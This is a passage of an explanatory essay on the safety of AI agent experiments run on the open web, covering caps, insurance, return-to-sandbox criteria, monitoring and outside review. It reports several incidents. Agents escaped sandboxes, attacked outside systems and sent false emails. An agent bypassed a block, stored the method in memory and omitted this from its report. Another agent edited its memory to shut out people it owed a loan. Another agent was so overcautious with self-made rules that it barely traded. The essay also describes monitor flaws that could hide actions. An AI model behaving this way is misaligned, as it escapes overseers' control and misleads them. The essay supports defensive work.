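Agents can set their own limits, with mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol, also trading on Manifold, refused all loans and gifts and capped each group of related bets at 25 mana or less. According to AI Digest's summary, which was written by a Claude model and may contain errors, Sol's rules became so elaborate that it hardly traded for weeks. After another agent passed on a viewer's criticism, Sol conceded that its controls were "not equivalent to platform rules" and made about sixteen trades that day.

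Sol was probably right to relax its caps, but they lasted only until someone argued against them. Opus 4.6 had rewritten its memory to shut out everyone who wanted the loan repaid. Researchers can't rely on a rule that the agent can edit, whether the agent makes it stricter or weaker.

Small losses can also add up. On election night in November, Sol lost 20 bets at once, averaging about nine mana each, for a total of 186 mana. A cap on each bet did not stop them from failing together.

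### Payment limits, identity, liability and insurance

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would move limits out of the prompt and into the systems that agents use. For payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign digital "mandates" that record what an agent may buy and on what terms, such as a maximum price. A merchant or card company can then refuse a purchase that the user didn't authorise. The title of an autumn post by Willison (2026) begins "We're going to need default hard budget caps". Defaults matter because people who set up an agent in a hurry rarely look for a spending limit.

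These measures would make the $500 card more reliable and easier to use. They would not change the bottom three rows of the table, since none of those actions involves a payment.

People often can't tell who is behind an agent, a separate problem that identification addresses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, report incidents and reverse some actions. Identification would help someone complain to the right organisation. It would also let websites block an agent that had caused trouble under another name, provided they refused agents without an identity.

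The confusion over who had sent Pike's email suggests that agents should identify who is running them as well as which model they use, because the operator is the one who can stop the agent. But this information helps mostly after the message has arrived.

Liability gives researchers a reason to care about losses that don't come out of the agent's budget. If Sage had to pay for damage its agents caused, it would have a financial interest in reviewing a program an agent publishes as carefully as it reviews a purchase. But a victim must prove who caused the harm, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. A small charity may also be unable to pay for a large accident, in which case the threat of being sued for more than it owns gives it little extra reason to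 be careful.

Compulsory insurance could help compensate victims when researchers can't pay for the damage. An insurer could also refuse to cover an experiment with no monitoring, or charge more for one that lets agents publish code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents and audits them against its own standard. But insurers normally base prices on past losses, and nobody has a reliable record of those for open-world experiments. A policy also has a maximum payout. If it is $1 million and an agent does $5 million of damage, the victims bear the other $4 million unless the researchers can pay.

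### Harms that grow with what is capped

A cap gives a real bound on harm when researchers know the most damage that one unit can do. If an agent may use at most *N* units of something, and no unit can cause more than *D* of damage, then:

*total harm ≤ N × D*

A $500 spending limit caps the loss from overspending at $500. A limit on messages doesn't cap harm in the same way, because a single message might waste two minutes of someone's time or lose them their job. Cutting the number of messages from 300 to three makes serious harm less likely but doesn't reduce how much harm the worst message could do.

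| Harm | What researchers can cap | Worst damage from one unit | Does a cap above zero bound the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Total dollars spent | One dollar | Yes, if the agent can't get credit |
| Time lost to dull, harmless emails | Messages sent | A few minutes | Yes, if the agent can't open another account |
| Unpaid debts | Amount borrowed | One dollar, plus interest | Yes, but only if lenders can see the limit |
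| Contracts with open-ended terms | Contracts signed | No fixed limit | No |
| False accusations | Messages or posts | Someone's reputation or safety | No |
| Harmful code | Files published | Depends on who runs it | No |
| Break-ins | Connections to outside systems | Depends on the system | No |

For the last four, researchers can have a person read each contract, message or file first, which makes harm less likely but doesn't limit its size. They can also sometimes reduce *D*, for instance by letting an agent use only contracts with a maximum payout. Otherwise, only a cap of zero firmly limits the harm. Claudius's email tool imposed such a cap, which held when Claudius came to believe that it was a person. The cap also prevented Anthropic from finding out how a real wholesaler would have treated Claudius.

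## When to move an experiment back into a sandbox

A sandbox, in effect, keeps an agent from doing anything to outsiders. Before researchers run an experiment in the open, they can set a return criterion, which is a condition that would make them move the experiment back into a sandbox. They need to set it in advance because people in the middle of an interesting experiment can usually find a reason to carry on.

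### Five possible criteria

The thresholds below are suggestions, and a team would have to adjust them to its own experiment.

| Criterion | What to measure | Possible threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model replaces the one for which the team accepted the risk | Model version, tools and active safeguards | Any change | It applies so often that staff may start waving new models through |
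| An agent passes a capability test | Success at attacking a simulated network | One complete success in ten attempts | Ability is a poor guide to what an agent will try |
| An unsanctioned action reaches an outsider | Actions outside a written scope | One | Some harm has already happened, and someone has to notice it |
| Agents produce more than people can review | Share of outgoing messages and code that someone checks first | Anything below 100% | A tired reviewer may approve everything |
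| Possible harm exceeds what the operator could repair or pay for | Worst plausible loss, compared with reserves and insurance | A loss larger than both together | Nobody can estimate the worst loss well |

A change of model is the easiest criterion to apply because it requires no interpretation. Under it, AISI would have reconsidered its agents' internet access before testing Mythos 5. But the Village grew from four models to 27 in about 17 months, or roughly one new model every three weeks. If Sage moved the whole Village back to a sandbox each time, little of the experiment would take place in the open world, so it would make more sense to move only the new model.

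A capability test can give earlier warning. AISI's results in May would have met the threshold in the table about two months before its agents targeted real people. But a hacking test would not have predicted the Village's thank-you emails. Jha and colleagues found that only five of their 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour rose steadily with capability across OpenAI's models, including searching websites for hidden files and getting around access restrictions.

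Tests of behaviour can miss things too. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks didn't reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise misconfigured so that the agent can't solve it without going out of scope, and the agent passes if it gives up. A team could use a similar exercise as a return criterion, which would probably reveal more about an agent's inclinations than a hacking score does.

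Moving an experiment back into a sandbox after a single unsanctioned action is a strict rule, but it would have stopped the Village's outreach after the false emails of November 2025, before an agent wrote to Rob Pike. The rule works better if it also covers attempts to get around a restriction. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

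This criterion gives a team a reason not to look for problems, because finding one would force it to stop. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found these cases through a broad review it began after the Hugging Face attack. A stopping rule therefore needs a fixed schedule of audits, so that an experiment doesn't continue just because nobody has checked for problems.

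Reviewing a random sample of agents' actions is a reasonable way to find long unsanctioned campaigns, but it is unlikely to stop a single email. If all the Village's agents worked at GPT-5.6 Sol's pace of about 78 actions an hour, they would take some 84,000 actions in a week of 1,080 agent-hours. Checking them all at five seconds each would take 117 hours, or about a week of full-time work for three people. One person could read a random 5% in less than a day. That sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one step of an unsanctioned effort that lasted 50 actions, but only a 34% chance for one that lasted eight, which is about how many actions an agent would take in the six minutes it took to email Pike.

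Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026, when it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to those environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Human reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee good reviews.

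The last criterion depends on the operator's size. Moonwell's faulty update lost $1.78 million, which would cover almost 15 years of the Village's running costs at the June 2026 rate. A large company could pay that and carry on, but a charity probably couldn't. Money also can't repair some damage, such as when a false accusation puts someone in danger. An operator would be sensible to treat a realistic chance of such damage as over the threshold, however much money it has.

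### How organisations stopped and restarted

Most of the organisations involved in the summer's incidents stopped their experiments only after their agents had reached outsiders. The table lists the requirements each organisation then set for itself.

| Organisation | What it stopped | Main changes before resuming | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | All runs of the July test, then its highest-risk cyber tests | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests | Most testing by 1 October |
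| Anthropic | External cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones; riskier training environments | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | Cyber tests and most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, after July | Model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access; two weeks of some training | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | One workload at a time |
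| OpenAI, after September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | No internet access, attacks on its own sandboxes and repairs | 1 October, after 11 days |

AISI took about an hour to stop its July test. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Restarting took about nine weeks. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default in tests like this one. AISI says it already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the work so far as a first phase, supported by the National Cyber Security Centre.

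Anthropic's rules for outside testers come closest to a written standard for returning to a sandbox. They apply to organisations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close human supervision. It has to stop and report if it succeeds.
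- Testers confirm that the task has a legitimate solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves the scope.

Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the sandbox, as happened in Anthropic's own incidents. In that case, the statement about access becomes false, and the model may conclude that the real websites it can see are part of a simulation.

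In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI ties its safeguards to the model's capability. It requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools. For the stronger Astra, it monitors every use of the model with tools. Reaching a higher capability level adds safeguards but doesn't automatically send the model back to a sandbox.

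These changes did not prevent another incident. In September a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and the company paused again. This time it moved training and testing to offline environments and set teams of agents to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression program. Its developers had fixed it in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

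Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its agents had found. It said it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is a much weaker claim than saying the agents can't get out. Moving an agent that is good at hacking back into a sandbox reduces the danger only to the extent that someone has tested the sandbox against an equally good attacker.

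Earlier in the summer, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods, then built evaluations from the incidents the model had caused. OpenAI reports that improvements on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that such evaluations help fix known faults, but not that they help find new ones.

### Writing down why a run is safe

In September OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". A safety case is one way to show the basis for such confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aerospace and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

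For the Village's email, a short safety case might make four claims:

1. No message leaves the Village's mail server until a person releases it.
2. The agents can't open another email account.
3. If they do, staff will find out within ten minutes.
4. Sage could put right whatever an agent might do in those ten minutes.

Each claim needs evidence. Sage could support the second claim by asking its most capable agent to try to open an account, and it could support the third by running unannounced drills. The email approval rule Binksmith describes would not support the first claim, because it relies on the agent obeying a prompt.

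The safety case would also determine when to move the agents back into the sandbox. If a new model joins, the evidence for the second claim is out of date, and if a drill takes an hour, the third claim is false. In either case, the agents go back to the sandbox until the argument holds again. This follows from the definition of a safety case that Anthropic borrows from AISI, which covers a system "for a given application in a given environment".

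Anthropic thinks a full safety case for an advanced model could run to hundreds of pages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that the method was still at an early stage and that developers and regulators would need the capacity to review the cases. A charity could manage a few pages, which should be enough for an experiment that can do little damage. A charity that can't make a convincing argument that a more dangerous experiment is safe probably shouldn't be running it.

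### What a copy of the web leaves out

Researchers would lose less by returning to a sandbox if it could include realistic copies of websites. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave screenshots of real websites to a coding agent, which built working copies with their own databases. The agent then tested each copy by using it and fixed the faults it found. On average, a copy took 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60. In June 2026, the Village cost $10,000 a month, enough for Sage to have built almost 2,800 copies.

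Four graduate students checked a sample and found that about 90% of the copies' functions worked, from 100% for navigation to 81% for search. The system couldn't produce a working copy of 39 of the 136 websites in an analysis of failures, often because start-up scripts were missing. Sites built around video or PDF files were also difficult to copy, though the coding agent could insert dummy files.

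Chae and colleagues trained small models on the copies and then tested them on real websites left out of training. One model's success rate rose from 11% to 25%, and another's from 13% to 20%. They argue that the gap between copy and original is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided the copy reproduces how the site works. Their results support this for finding things and filling in forms. But they had to drop 80 of the 300 test tasks because some websites block agents, which the copies didn't do.

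A copied website also lacks the people who run the real one. An agent can send a message through a copy of a charity's contact form, but nobody at the charity will be annoyed by it, ignore it or write back with an offer. Researchers could have another model play the charity, but they would then be studying how one model simulates a charity. An experiment on how strangers respond would therefore lose most of its value in a sandbox.

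It is also hard to know which websites to copy. Jha and colleagues copied the researchers' homepages that their agents would visit first, but when files were missing, the agents searched elsewhere, most often on GitHub, Bing and the Internet Archive. The team left the rest of the web connected because it lacked the resources to host a full copy of the internet and didn't want to fill real sites with invented profiles.

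Prompted by peer reviewers, Jha and colleagues later checked every outgoing connection in the runs with unsafe behaviour and found no unauthorised contact with third parties. They still released their code with outside connections off by default and their own websites as targets. This is a sensible precaution for other people who run the code, but it may change the results, because the study measures how agents react when something on the web is missing, and nearly everything is missing in an offline version.

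An agent may also recognise a test more easily if the sandbox's web is incomplete. The Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann's report, calls such awareness and related behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Sandbox tests therefore provide better evidence that an agent should stay in the sandbox than that it is ready to leave.

### Between the sandbox and the open web

Researchers can limit an agent to a list of approved internet destinations, such as a site for downloading software and copies of a few shopping sites, instead of cutting off its access entirely. This works well when the task is narrow and the approved sites don't let visitors post anything. GitHub would be a poor choice, because an agent that can fetch code there may also be able to write to the code's maintainers, as AISI's agent did.

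A block also has to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it. In a small pilot by Jha and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrieve a data file that had never existed and worked out that its container was blocking one website. It stopped and wrote down what it had found. But it was running in a mode that keeps an agent going until it reaches its goal, and when prompted to continue, it got around the block in two ways. It saved instructions for doing so in its memory, where later agents could find them, and didn't mention this in its final answer.

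Live monitoring leaves more of the web open, but how well it works depends heavily on what happens after the monitor finds something. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is fast for a large company but too slow to stop an irreversible action, such as sending an email, so a monitor has to be able to block those actions.

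OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Even if the Village's entire budget had been spent on running models, a similar system would have added only about $2,000 a month in June 2026, not counting the staff to answer its alerts. Such a system could also miss some of what agents do. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

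Another option is to stop an agent after a set number of steps. Jha and colleagues found that runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average, so a limit would cut some of the unsafe runs short. It would also stop many agents that were solving a problem legitimately, and in a preliminary analysis the team found that this would make the agents much less useful.

Sage could also separate its agents by ability. Binksmith explains that it already has one chat room for the most capable model from each leading developer and the best open-source model, and another for the rest. The stronger group could work in a sandbox while the weaker one stayed on the open web. Sage would have to cut the link between the rooms, since an agent in the sandbox could otherwise ask one outside to send its emails. This arrangement would also prevent Sage from seeing how the newest agents deal with real people, which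 is much of what the open-world experiment is for.

### Who makes the decision

Researchers tend to want their own experiments to continue, so a good criterion leaves little to their judgment. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff who are unsure have to pause, so anyone who wants to continue has to justify it.

Applying criteria such as a change of model or a message to an unapproved address takes hardly any judgment, and software could enforce them. Deciding when to reopen an experiment is harder, and an outsider would help most with that decision. But the outside reviewers of 2026 have had limited independence. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

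Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

Government bodies can lose access to new models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI would also be an odd choice as sole judge because it ran one of the experiments that went wrong.

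Ajeya Cotra told Axios that the field needs rules that everyone agrees on and someone enforces "uniformly and fairly". Until those rules exist, the companies that supply the models are best placed to impose conditions. Anthropic's rules for testers don't cover customers who use its models with safeguards on, so they wouldn't apply to most of what happens in the Village. Anthropic could extend a lighter version to anyone who runs agents among the public for research, and require a named outsider to agree before a suspended experiment restarts.

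For a project of Sage's size, that person could be one of the researchers who already study the Village's transcripts, provided their funding didn't depend on the decision. Anyone on the team should be able to stop the experiment, but only the outsider should be able to approve its return to the open web. The outsider would need to know exactly what had been running. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends recording each test's configuration, so that if someone discovers a faulty set-up months later, the evaluator can tell which runs it affected.
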